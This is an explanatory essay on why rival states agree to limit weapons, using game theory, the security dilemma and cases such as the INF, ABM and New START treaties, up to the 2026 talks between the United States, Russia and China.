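# When States Agree to Limit Weapons: Mutual Interest, Escalation Risk and Weapons That Favour Offence

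## What is arms control, and how common is it?

Arms control is military cooperation between states that may fight each other, meant to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. The best-known examples are the nuclear treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed during the Cold War, but the practice is older and broader. It also includes the demilitarised zones that keep two armies apart after a war, the international ban on biological weapons, and the limits that the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany at Versailles.

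The definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman calls it the most generally accepted definition and notes that it is based on an agreement's goals rather than its content. An agreement can therefore qualify even if it destroys no weapons. Agreements between states on good terms can also qualify, because an ally may later become an opponent.

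As well as defining arms control, Schelling and Halperin claimed that military relations with potential enemies involve "strong elements of mutual interest". Michael Krepon reprinted the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year as their book, says in game theory terms that preparing for war, and even war itself, is not zero-sum, which means that one side's loss need not be the other's gain.

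The idea that the superpowers had common interests was contentious when Schelling and Halperin wrote about it. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), recalled that in the late 1950s talk of common interests with Moscow could be seen as softness on communism. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers might negotiate about something. Schelling and Halperin added that the two sides shared an interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict, because both sides could lose a nuclear war.

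### How it differs from disarmament

Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons, and its advocates generally hold that the weapons themselves cause wars. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, describe arms control as a means to security, which may or may not require fewer weapons. They even allow that two states might agree to increase some kinds of weapon if this improved crisis stability. A crisis is stable when neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so.

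If two rivals each keep their few missiles at known sites, either could lose all of them to a surprise attack, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first. If both add missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, the world has more missiles but both rivals have less reason to fire first. In one of the essays that Krepon quotes, Henry Kissinger wanted something close to this, with retaliatory forces that no first strike could destroy.

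Arms control and disarmament overlap. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons abolish whole classes of arms, and according to Larsen and Wirtz, the United States joined them because it judged that such weapons would not add to its security even if other states kept theirs. Even so, some disarmers regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors for dropping the goal of general disarmament, which negotiators had pursued since 1945 with no tangible result.

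### The forms it takes

An arms control agreement can ban a class of weapon, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did for certain American and Soviet land-based missiles. It can cap the number of weapons, as New START did for the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia until February 2026. It can restrict where states station their forces. It can also prohibit the use of a weapon in war but not its manufacture, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did for poison gas.

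States can limit their use of weapons without a written agreement. Early in the Second World War they observed some limits on bombing cities, and the armies in Europe refrained from using poison gas on the battlefield throughout the war. Jervis cites both as evidence that even enemies at war can cooperate, though he adds that one side or the other may have miscalculated its own interests. The same doubt applies to most tacit restraint, because an observer cannot easily tell whether a state that does not use a weapon is honouring an understanding or has no use for the weapon.

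States can limit weapons without a treaty. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article in the journal *World Politics*, compares acting alone, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to slow an arms race. In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow each announced its own nuclear cuts without negotiating a treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal under which the two governments would do nothing drastic for six months after New START lapsed.

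Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as a hotline between capitals or advance notice of a military exercise, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control is broad enough to include them, since a hotline may prevent an accidental war. They are still worth distinguishing from weapons limits, because a government that installs a hotline gives up no weapon and need not trust its rival to give one up. A hotline between two rivals is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a limit.

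### Why states arm when they would rather not

Some states arm because they mean to attack. It is harder to explain why states that would all accept the status quo arm anyway. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced much of this to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Unlike a householder who puts bars on the windows, a state that buys warships for protection alarms its neighbours, and no higher authority exists to reassure them.

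Jervis's example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, but that "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis judged Grey half right, because Germany did build its navy against Britain. But the British often overlooked that German colonies and trade were at the mercy of the Royal Navy in any quarrel, whatever London intended.

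The security dilemma does not explain every arms build-up. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a statesman with limited and legitimate grievances, and Jervis himself thinks this policy helped to destroy Europe. Scholars who see aggressive states as the main cause of war conclude that strength and credible threats keep the peace, so they expect less from arms control.

Theorists often describe the choice between arming and restraint with two simple games. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, a group of hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects whom the police question separately, each tempted to inform on the other. For two states the games differ only in how each state ranks the four possible outcomes, with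 1 as the best:

| Outcome, seen by one state | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It arms while its rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back while its rival arms | 4 | 4 |

The top two rows are in opposite order in the two games, so the reasons for arming differ. In a stag hunt, a state arms only because it fears that its rival will. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also hopes to get ahead, although cooperation can still be worthwhile if the same rivals face the choice repeatedly. Governments rarely know which ranking their rival holds, and they cannot promise that their successors will share their own.

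Officials sometimes rank outcomes this way. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would have been spent. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It left out the outcome in which neither side built, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

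Two other terms, monitoring and the offence-defence balance, often appear in explanations of when rivals agree. Monitoring means finding out whether a rival is keeping to a limit. States can do this on their own, for example with satellites and spies, or with the rival's help, through inspections, overflights or declarations. Monitoring is hard because access that proves compliance can also expose military secrets. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, and scholars dispute how to measure it.

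### Few agreements, many arms

Vaynman dates the earliest identifiable arms control agreement to 1713 and counts about 225 bilateral and multilateral agreements since then. This is fewer than one a year, which she describes as "just somewhat more frequent than interstate war". Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, add that most agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century.

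The count includes terms that winners imposed on losers but excludes unwritten agreements. It also gives a treaty among most of the world's states the same weight as a minor deal between two neighbours. It is therefore a poor guide to how much arming these agreements have prevented, but good evidence that governments seldom sign them.

By comparison, states arm constantly. Coe and Vaynman put the world's military spending in 2016 at about 2.2% of world output. Data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) show the same share for 2016 and 2.5% for 2025. Spending in 2025 came to $2,887 billion, or $352 per person. After inflation, the total rose by 41% between 2016 and 2025, and 2025 was the eleventh year of growth in a row. Over the same decade, American spending grew by 11%, Chinese by 62% and Russian by 96%.

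Some of this money would have been spent even if states had reached more arms control agreements. Nigeria raised its military spending by 55% in 2025 as insurgencies worsened, and a treaty with a neighbouring state would have done little to prevent that. But rivalry between states explains a great deal of arming. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the three contests they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries: the one over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

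The spending is puzzling because arming, like war, uses up wealth that the two sides could have shared. Suppose two states split something worth 100 equally, but one could spend 10 on weapons and force a 60–40 split. After paying for the weapons, it would have 50 and its rival 40. If it instead stays unarmed and the rival grants it 55, they end with 55 and 45, and both are better off. Coe and Vaynman argue that the fear of secret cheating alone cannot explain why states miss such bargains, because a state could always let its rival inspect.

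Some scholars reject the premise that states gain from cooperating on arms control. They argue that a state will always prefer a military lead or a strong defence to a rival's promise, and that treaties merely record what powerful states already meant to do. Vaynman assumes the gains exist and does not try to settle this dispute, so her count measures missed chances only if one accepts that assumption.

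Events in 2026 give the sceptics some support. When New START expired in February, the United States and Russia had no treaty limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. President Trump wants a successor that includes China. As AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out, China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. The three leaders met in Shenzhen in November and pledged to discuss nuclear risks. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

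Rivals do sometimes agree all the same, and scholars have proposed several conditions that make it more likely:

- Both sides gain more from a limit than from arming.
- Relations improve first or, as Vaynman argues, political upheaval creates new doubt about what a rival wants.
- Both fear that a crisis or an accident could escalate into a war that neither wants.
- The offence-defence balance favours agreement, though scholars differ on which way it has to tilt.
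- The weapon would leave both sides worse off if both had it.
- The rivals face a common enemy.
- Each can check the other's compliance without learning too much else.

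## When do rivals gain more from a limit than from arming?

Two rivals share an interest in a limit when each would rather both sides hold back than both sides arm. They can still have incompatible aims on other issues, and each may most prefer to arm alone. This shared interest exists in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, yet states in either position often arm. Their choices depend on how much they value each of the four outcomes (both arm, neither arms, or only one or the other does) and on what they expect each other to do.

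### The four payoffs

In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that the fear of holding back while a rival arms drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but a state that a surprise attack could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent and did not need to threaten others to protect itself. Austria had strong powers around it and feared that foreign revolutions would spread. It could protect itself only by threatening others, and its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to intervene in other states' affairs.

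A state has less reason to arm alone if a military lead would bring it little. More weapons may not win it any territory, or the territory it wins may be poor or costly to garrison. Aggression can also make later cooperation harder. After 1871 Bismarck wanted the other powers to help him preserve the status quo, but they distrusted him because of his earlier wars. Weapons that favour the attacker, by contrast, make arming alone more tempting.

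Benefits from cooperation, by contrast, give states a reason to avoid conflict. In the 1970s Ethiopia asked for a guarantee that the Territory of Afars and Issas, now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the territory replied that the railway between them was already the best possible guarantee, because the territory depended on its revenue. Jervis doubted that such ties are enough to prevent war between large economies. The United States, for example, was Japan's most important trading partner before they fought each other in the Second World War.

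Rivals also have more reason to hold back if an arms race would harm them badly, but only up to a point. If mutual arming is worse for each side than holding back alone, they are playing chicken, in which each tries to convince the other that it will never back down. Large benefits from cooperation can have a similar effect, because either side can threaten to end it unless it gets more. De Gaulle did this successfully when he threatened to break up the Common Market. Jervis therefore thought the best situation was one in which a state would lose little if its rival cheated but would lose a great deal in the long run if cooperation collapsed.

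Governments can try to change what a rival gains from arming or from accepting limits. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, since a less vulnerable rival has less to fear from restraint. *Under the gun*, from the European think tank ECFR, recommends pressure instead. It argues that Russia will not take limits seriously while it has a military advantage on its western flank, so Europe must rearm first. Rearming would reduce what Russia could gain by arming alone. But Jervis warned that a rival under pressure may conclude that it faces an aggressor, and that it can refuse to cooperate unless deadlock is its worst outcome.

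### How much must the future matter?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state receives these payoffs in each period:

- 3 if both sides hold back
- 1 if both arm
- 5 if it arms alone
- 0 if it holds back alone

If the two states meet only once, each does better by arming, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival limits its weapons, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival arms. Both therefore arm and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had limited their weapons.

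Suppose the two states face the same choice in every period, and each holds back until the other arms, then arms for good. Let *w* be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the present one. If *w* is 0.9, a gain next period counts for 90% as much as the same gain now. The weight is lower if leaders are impatient or doubt that the deal will outlast their government.

A state that keeps to the deal receives:

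3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

A state that cheats receives 5 once and 1 in every later period:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Keeping to the deal is at least as good if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives:

3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w* = 5 − 4*w*, so *w* ≥ 0.5

If the cheating goes unseen for one further period, the cheat receives 5 twice before the deal ends:

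3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*)(1 + *w*) + *w*² = 5 − 4*w*², so *w*² ≥ 0.5 and *w* ≥ 0.71

The threshold also moves when the payoffs change:

| Change to the example | Lowest *w* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 |
| Arming alone pays 4 instead of 5 | 0.33 |
| Mutual restraint pays 4 instead of 3 | 0.25 |
| Mutual arming pays 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.44 |
| Cheating goes unseen for one further period | 0.71 |
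| Cheating goes unseen for two further periods | 0.79 |

These calculations leave out the payoff from holding back alone, which Jervis thought the most important, because they assume that each state is sure its rival will start by holding back. Once a state doubts this, that payoff matters a great deal.

Let *w* be 0.8, and suppose the rival might arm whatever the state does. Against a cooperative rival, holding back at first is worth 15 in total and arming from the start is worth 9. Against a rival that always arms, holding back at first is worth 4 and arming from the start is worth 5. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival is cooperative is at least one in seven. If a state that holds back while its rival arms gets −10 instead of 0, the required chance rises to about 65%.

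When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how dangerous a Soviet lead would be. Opponents of the programme thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive one, while advocates thought it would make catastrophe almost certain.

In a real rivalry, unlike in the game, a state that has lost a war because its rival cheated cannot punish the cheat, so the threat of punishment may not sustain restraint where a short lead in arms would be decisive. The threshold also shows only that restraint can last. If each state expects the other to arm in every period, both will arm and both expectations will prove correct, however much the states value the future.

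Jervis suggested two remedies. Inspection gives early warning of cheating but can also expose secrets. States can also divide one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each can see whether the other has kept its word before risking much. He added that a government should reassure its rival by stressing its own gains from cooperation. However, a rival who believes this may ask for a larger share.

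### Paying for a result that the rivals could have agreed

In the example, each side loses 2 in every period of mutual arming and neither gets ahead. Arming, like war, is a costly way to settle who gets what. If two rivals can foresee the balance of forces that an arms race would produce, they can write that balance into a treaty and save the money.

Rivals may fail to reach an agreement because they disagree about who would win. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, blames the failure to negotiate a ceasefire in Ukraine largely on each side's belief that it can win. Rivals may also fail to reach an agreement when they expect the same result but fear that the stronger party will later demand more.

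This reasoning implies that most agreements should leave the balance of power roughly where it was. Working with Jordan Becker, Lippert tested the point on 29 European agreements about non-nuclear forces, signed between 1919 and 2015. In 22 of them the existing balance or battle line stayed in place. The stronger side accepted a relative loss in the other seven, though it never ended up weaker than its rival. In three of the seven it gave up its lead and accepted parity:

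- Britain, with the United States, in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922
- the Soviet Union in the INF Treaty of 1987
- the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe

Even a treaty that merely ratifies the existing balance can save both sides the cost of a race.

Lippert and Becker expected stronger states to accept a loss when they were short of resources and either saw the wider international order as stable or saw the balance with their rival as dangerously unstable. In all four cases where all three conditions held, the stronger side accepted a loss. The INF Treaty shows how this can happen. The Soviet Union had more of the missiles it covered, but feared a costly arms race and a first strike on Moscow, while Soviet missiles of the same type did not threaten Washington.

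Money seems to have mattered most. By the study's coding, the stronger side made concessions in five of the nine cases in which it was short of resources, but in only two of the twenty in which it was not. One of those two was the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935, in which Britain let the German fleet grow from 14% to 35% of the British fleet's tonnage. Lippert suggests that Britain felt able to do this partly because it believed the French army would help deter Germany. The sample contains only signed agreements, so it cannot show how often strong states under the same financial pressure refused to sign one.

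### Disarmament, stability and advantage

So far we have assumed that each state has a single set of payoffs, but officials in the same government want different things from a treaty. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) traces three purposes to different theories of what causes war. People who blame arms makers and the militarist culture around them want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, and would limit only those weapons. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning limits that keep those states weaker than their peaceful neighbours.

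It is hard to see why a rival would sign a treaty meant to put it at a disadvantage. Maurer describes four ways in which it could happen:

- The other side tricks it.
- Its leader is politically weak and needs an agreement at home, as some observers think Gorbachev did.
- Each side gains a different advantage. In 1922 the United States secured a 10-to-6 lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, but promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger close to home.
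- Each side expects the long run to favour itself.

His main case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Supporters of stability disliked such defences because a state that could shoot down its rival's surviving missiles would have less to fear from striking first. President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to build them and proposed a dozen sites in 1969. He and his deputy, David Packard, believed American electronics would produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could.

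In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of the missile defence programme, and the vice-president broke the tie. By the autumn Laird and Packard doubted that they would get their twelve sites, so they began to favour a strict limit that would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress was willing to fund. Congress had taken away the outcome in which the United States armed alone, and without a treaty they expected the Soviet Union to build defences that the United States could not match. The State Department and the arms control agency also wanted a low limit, but for the sake of stability.

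The treaty allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one. Officials who wanted an advantage also won the right to continue research and some testing, and a withdrawal clause. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, held both views. He told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". In the 1980s disarmament campaigners also came to support the treaty, as a basis for deep cuts in offensive weapons. By the late 1990s many of those who sought an advantage thought American technology was ready, and in December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw.

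Maurer concludes that successful agreements have served several purposes at once and tend to end when they no longer serve enough of them. The ABM case supports this well on the American side, but less so on the Soviet side, where evidence about motives is scarce and mixed. Laird supported the treaty without believing in stability, which undermines the familiar account that both superpowers limited their weapons because they shared that belief. Cameron (2025) also questions this account.

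### Are the rivals' aims incompatible?

Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States shares no useful interest in limits with Russia or China. He says that both countries want to replace the world order Washington wants to preserve, and that they will not bargain away weapons that serve that aim. He favours regular talks with both governments, but expects the talks to reveal more disagreement than they resolve.

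If he is right, the earlier arithmetic no longer supports restraint. Suppose a state seeking to overturn the existing order gets 2 from an arms race, only 1 from mutual restraint and, as before, 5 from arming alone. The threshold for *w* is then 4/3. But *w* cannot exceed 1, because a state cannot value the next period more than the present one, so no amount of patience or inspection would make restraint hold.

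His main historical evidence is what followed the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped that Moscow would see no need for large offensive forces if both countries stayed open to attack, but the greatest Soviet build-up of weapons able to destroy American missiles came after the treaty. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, makes a similar point about later decades, when the United States stopped nuclear testing and delayed new weapons, and China expanded its arsenal anyway. Both writers blame the American habit of assuming that rivals think the same way. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, on the Soviet Union: "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build".

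This is good evidence that American restraint alone will not produce restraint elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the two sides had no common interest in a limit. Trachtenberg writes that Moscow used arms control to hold back American technology in areas where Moscow lagged. The Soviets gained this from the ABM Treaty, while Laird thought the United States gained by stopping a Soviet deployment that Congress would not let him match. Although their aims differed, both sides preferred the treaty to the alternative they expected.

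The sceptics also point to a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating, including Russia's violation of the INF Treaty. Dodge argues that the United States keeps to treaties, and even to their spirit, while its adversaries ignore them when convenient. A state may cheat even when it shares an interest in the limit, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but restraint lasts only if the other side responds to cheating. In the example, a rival that cheats and faces no response gets 5 in every period and has no reason to stop.

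In *House of Cards* (1992), Colin Gray objected more broadly that agreements merely reflect the state of political relations, drawing on the naval treaties between the world wars and the American–Soviet talks that began in 1969. In his view, the hostility that makes states need arms control also keeps them from agreeing to it, and once the hostility fades they no longer need it. Arms control is therefore "either impossible or unimportant". The United States, for example, does not need an arms treaty with Britain or France.

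The historical record shows that hostile states can negotiate over arms limits. Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, notes that the superpowers discussed a nuclear test ban during the Berlin and Cuban crises and began talks on strategic weapons during the Vietnam War, but that the United States and China had officially discussed nuclear restraint very little when he wrote. He concludes that hostility matters in combination with the balance of forces and how similarly the two sides think about nuclear weapons. Eight of the 29 agreements in Lippert's European data were made when the stronger side saw the wider order as unstable. But the stronger side accepted parity in only three cases, all in calmer times, which fits Gray's view that hostile states will not make large concessions.

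The claim that agreements are "unimportant" is harder to test, because a follower of Gray can dismiss any agreement between hostile states as trivial unless he says in advance what would count as important. *In Defense of Arms-Control* (Croft, 1996) replies that such critics define arms control too narrowly. If hotlines count as arms control, an agreement can be important without limiting any weapon.

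In 1991 Jervis wrote that the fundamental postulate of arms control is that hostile states almost always share important military interests. He argued that this can be true even if one of them is highly aggressive, because each may still attack out of fear that the other is about to. So even if Trachtenberg is right about what Russia and China want, a limit that made surprise attack harder could still benefit both of them and the United States.

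Jervis accepted that the argument has limits. If leaders believe that they are safe only with military superiority, at most one side can feel safe, and arms control becomes pointless or even dangerous. He also thought that most wars come from political conflict. He found it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off just after it began if they could have gone back to the way things were before.

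## Must relations improve before rivals can agree?

Hostile states may share an interest in a limit for years without acting on it. The record gives mixed support to the common explanation that their relations must improve first. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Washington and Moscow agreed to limit strategic weapons in 1972, during a thaw, and again in 2002, but negotiated the 1987 INF Treaty amid tension.

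The two sides also did not trust each other to comply. During the INF talks, the Soviet Union was building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, and it was encrypting missile test data it had promised to share. The violations remained unresolved until 1989. Egel and Vaynman conclude that a government needs to believe that its rival sees some benefit in a deal, but does not need to trust that rival. Their examples show that good relations are not strictly necessary, though they may still help.

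### How doubt about a rival can help

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival, which political scientists usually treat as a cause of conflict, can also make arms control possible. One important source of this uncertainty, in Vaynman's account, is upheaval in the rival's domestic politics, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests.

States that expect each other to show restraint have little need for a treaty, because they can hold back informally and avoid the burden of monitoring. If one of them goes through a political upheaval, the other becomes less sure that the restraint will last and may hedge by seeking a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that expect each other to cheat do not sign agreements. If upheaval makes one of them wonder whether its old enemy might now comply, it may risk an agreement,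 but only with monitoring intrusive enough to guard against cheating.

Vaynman defines uncertainty by supposing that a rival has either a strong or a weak incentive to cheat. An observer who is 90% sure which it is will guess wrong one time in ten. If the observer thinks the two are equally likely, either guess will be wrong half the time, and uncertainty is at its highest. Uncertainty therefore grows as the estimated chance of a strong incentive moves from either extreme towards 50%, which can happen without the observer deciding that an enemy has become a friend.

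The payoffs used earlier (3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual arming and 0 for holding back while the rival arms) can show how one calculation produces both hedging and risk-taking. Suppose that light monitoring costs 0.1 and reveals cheating late, which raises the 0 to 0.5 before the cost. Heavy monitoring costs 0.4 and reveals cheating in time for the state to arm too, which raises the 0 to 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival will cheat, the options compare as follows:

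| Option | Expected value | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Informal restraint | 3 − 3*p* | below 0.2 |
| Agreement with light monitoring | 2.9 − 2.5*p* | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Agreement with heavy monitoring | 2.6 − 2*p* | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| No restraint | 1 | above 0.8 |

If the chance that a former partner will cheat rises from 10% to 40%, a lightly monitored agreement becomes the best choice. If the chance that an enemy will cheat falls from 90% to 70%, a heavily monitored agreement becomes the best choice.

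Vaynman's view is closer than it first appears to the common view that relations must improve first. A state that is 90% sure its enemy will cheat can become less sure only by thinking somewhat better of that enemy. So when enemies take a risk on an agreement, their expectations of each other have already improved, though far less than the word "trust" suggests. Hedging is a clearer exception, because the agreement then follows a worsening of expectations.

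### Testing the idea

In her 2014 doctoral dissertation, Vaynman tested the theory on a dataset of agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After she controlled for other influences, leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. As she expected, their effect on monitoring depended on the two states' previous relations.

These results support the theory, but agreements are so rare that even a large proportional increase in their likelihood may leave one unlikely in any given year. The data record riots and changes of leader but not how foreign officials interpreted them, so only case histories can show whether upheaval made agreement more likely by creating doubt.

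Vaynman treats the Lahore Declaration of 1999, between India and Pakistan, as a hedge. Relations had eased modestly in the 1990s, and elections had then brought new leaders to power in both countries. The two governments agreed to notify each other of missile tests but did not agree to inspections. However, both had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which gave them another reason to want such an agreement. Within months of the declaration, the two countries were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir.

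The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel is her example of a risk taken after a war. Two years earlier, riots over food prices had shaken Egypt and an election had brought a new party to power in Israel. The treaty demilitarised parts of the Sinai peninsula and provided for international observers.

Iran's experience is more mixed. After electing a new president in 2013, Iran agreed to extensive inspections in the 2015 nuclear deal. But in 2009, during mass protests over a disputed election, a proposal to swap Iranian uranium for reactor fuel collapsed when politicians from rival factions attacked it. Upheaval may make a government worth approaching but also leave it too weak to follow through on a deal.

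### The INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach western Europe but not the United States. In 1979 NATO decided to station American missiles in Europe from 1983 and to offer talks in the meantime.

The talks began in Geneva in 1981. President Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles. Many American officials expected Moscow to refuse, since it would be giving up existing weapons in exchange for planned ones. Moscow wanted British and French missiles included in the Western total, while Washington wanted equality between the superpowers alone. Vigil argues in *The Nuclear Arms Race in Europe* that such conflicting definitions of nuclear equality undermined efforts to reach an agreement. In 1982 the two chief negotiators worked out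 a compromise during a walk in the woods, but neither government accepted it. The Soviet delegation left the talks in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived.

Brezhnev died in 1982, and his two immediate successors had died by March 1985. These changes of leader brought no treaty, so turnover alone was not enough to produce one. Gorbachev, who took over next, gave American officials more reason to question their old assumptions. He replaced Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for 28 years, and in January 1986 proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. Americans could read that proposal as a real change of policy or as propaganda.

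Soviet leaders also had reason to be unsure about US intentions. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and wanted to build missile defences. But in late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers noted that Reagan was losing popularity, his party had lost ground in the midterm elections, and he faced a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders must have asked themselves whether the United States was now serious about restraint, though she concedes that precise accounts are scarce.

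The evidence of American doubt is better. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers gathered in his Miami hotel room to settle the remaining issues in the draft treaty. Their top issue was how to verify compliance. According to Vaynman, they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty three months later.

It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could visit listed sites at short notice, watch the destruction of missiles and keep a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. Earlier Soviet leaders had resisted such access because it could expose military secrets. Egel and Vaynman add that those leaders also feared openness would lead Soviet citizens to doubt their system. In the mid-1980s the leadership came to think it needed less secrecy.

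Washington also had secrets to protect. It had first sought the right to inspect almost any site, but backed away as officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in America. A complete ban made the compromise easier, because a single missile would be a violation and inspectors did not have to count how many each side had kept.

The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), the last of the missiles was out of service by 1991.

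### Doubt or reform?

Writing in 1991, Jervis thought it was probably no accident that progress in arms control had coincided with liberalisation in the Soviet Union, both unprecedented. He thought internal change there had done more for arms control than new technology, clever ideas or shifts in the balance of power. Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia* similarly argues that the most ambitious treaties came only as the Cold War was ending.

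Jervis and Vaynman both think that change inside the Soviet Union mattered, but they disagree about whether the change had to be real and benign or whether the possibility of change was enough. The INF Treaty supports Vaynman, because when Reagan signed it, Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, communist parties still ruled eastern Europe, and his advisers had recently disagreed about what Gorbachev wanted. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe (1990) and START I (1991), which cut strategic weapons, fit Jervis's account better because they came after communist rule in eastern Europe had collapsed.

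Vaynman's theory explains only part of even the INF case. Doubt in Washington can explain why Americans took a risk on an agreement, but not why Moscow agreed to destroy about 1,850 missiles in return for about 850 American ones. Gorbachev's new thinking more plausibly explains the Soviet decision, and American pressure may also have contributed. *The End of Treaty Nostalgia* credits NATO's missiles with getting Moscow to negotiate, although the Soviet delegation first responded to them by walking out of the talks.

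People also disagree about whether relations were good or bad in 1987. Vaynman calls her chapter on the treaty "Agreement at the Height of Tension", whereas *The End of Treaty Nostalgia* puts it in the closing phase of the Cold War. Officials at the time could not know that the Cold War was about to end. A government that waits for relations to improve before negotiating may therefore fail to recognise when they have improved.

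### After New START

The end of New START is a current test of these ideas. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. They signed it in 2010, when relations were fairly good and both presidents had taken office within the previous two years, so its origins fit either explanation.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia also stopped exchanging data. But it kept to the treaty's limits and offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, Washington never formally replied, and Trump rejected the offer on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired. Albertson (2026) recounts in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* that Trump instead promised a "new, improved,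 and modernized Treaty".

The three governments have since taken these positions:

- **The United States** wants an agreement that includes China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio points to China's "vast and rapidly growing stockpile", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). Trump says that he raised the subject with Xi in Beijing in May.
- **Russia** blames Washington for the treaty's end. By August there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In September, however, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported.
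- **China** has long resisted formal nuclear talks, but its arsenal is growing, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. In May China joined Russia in criticising Washington for letting the treaty lapse, Gulf Today (2026) reported.

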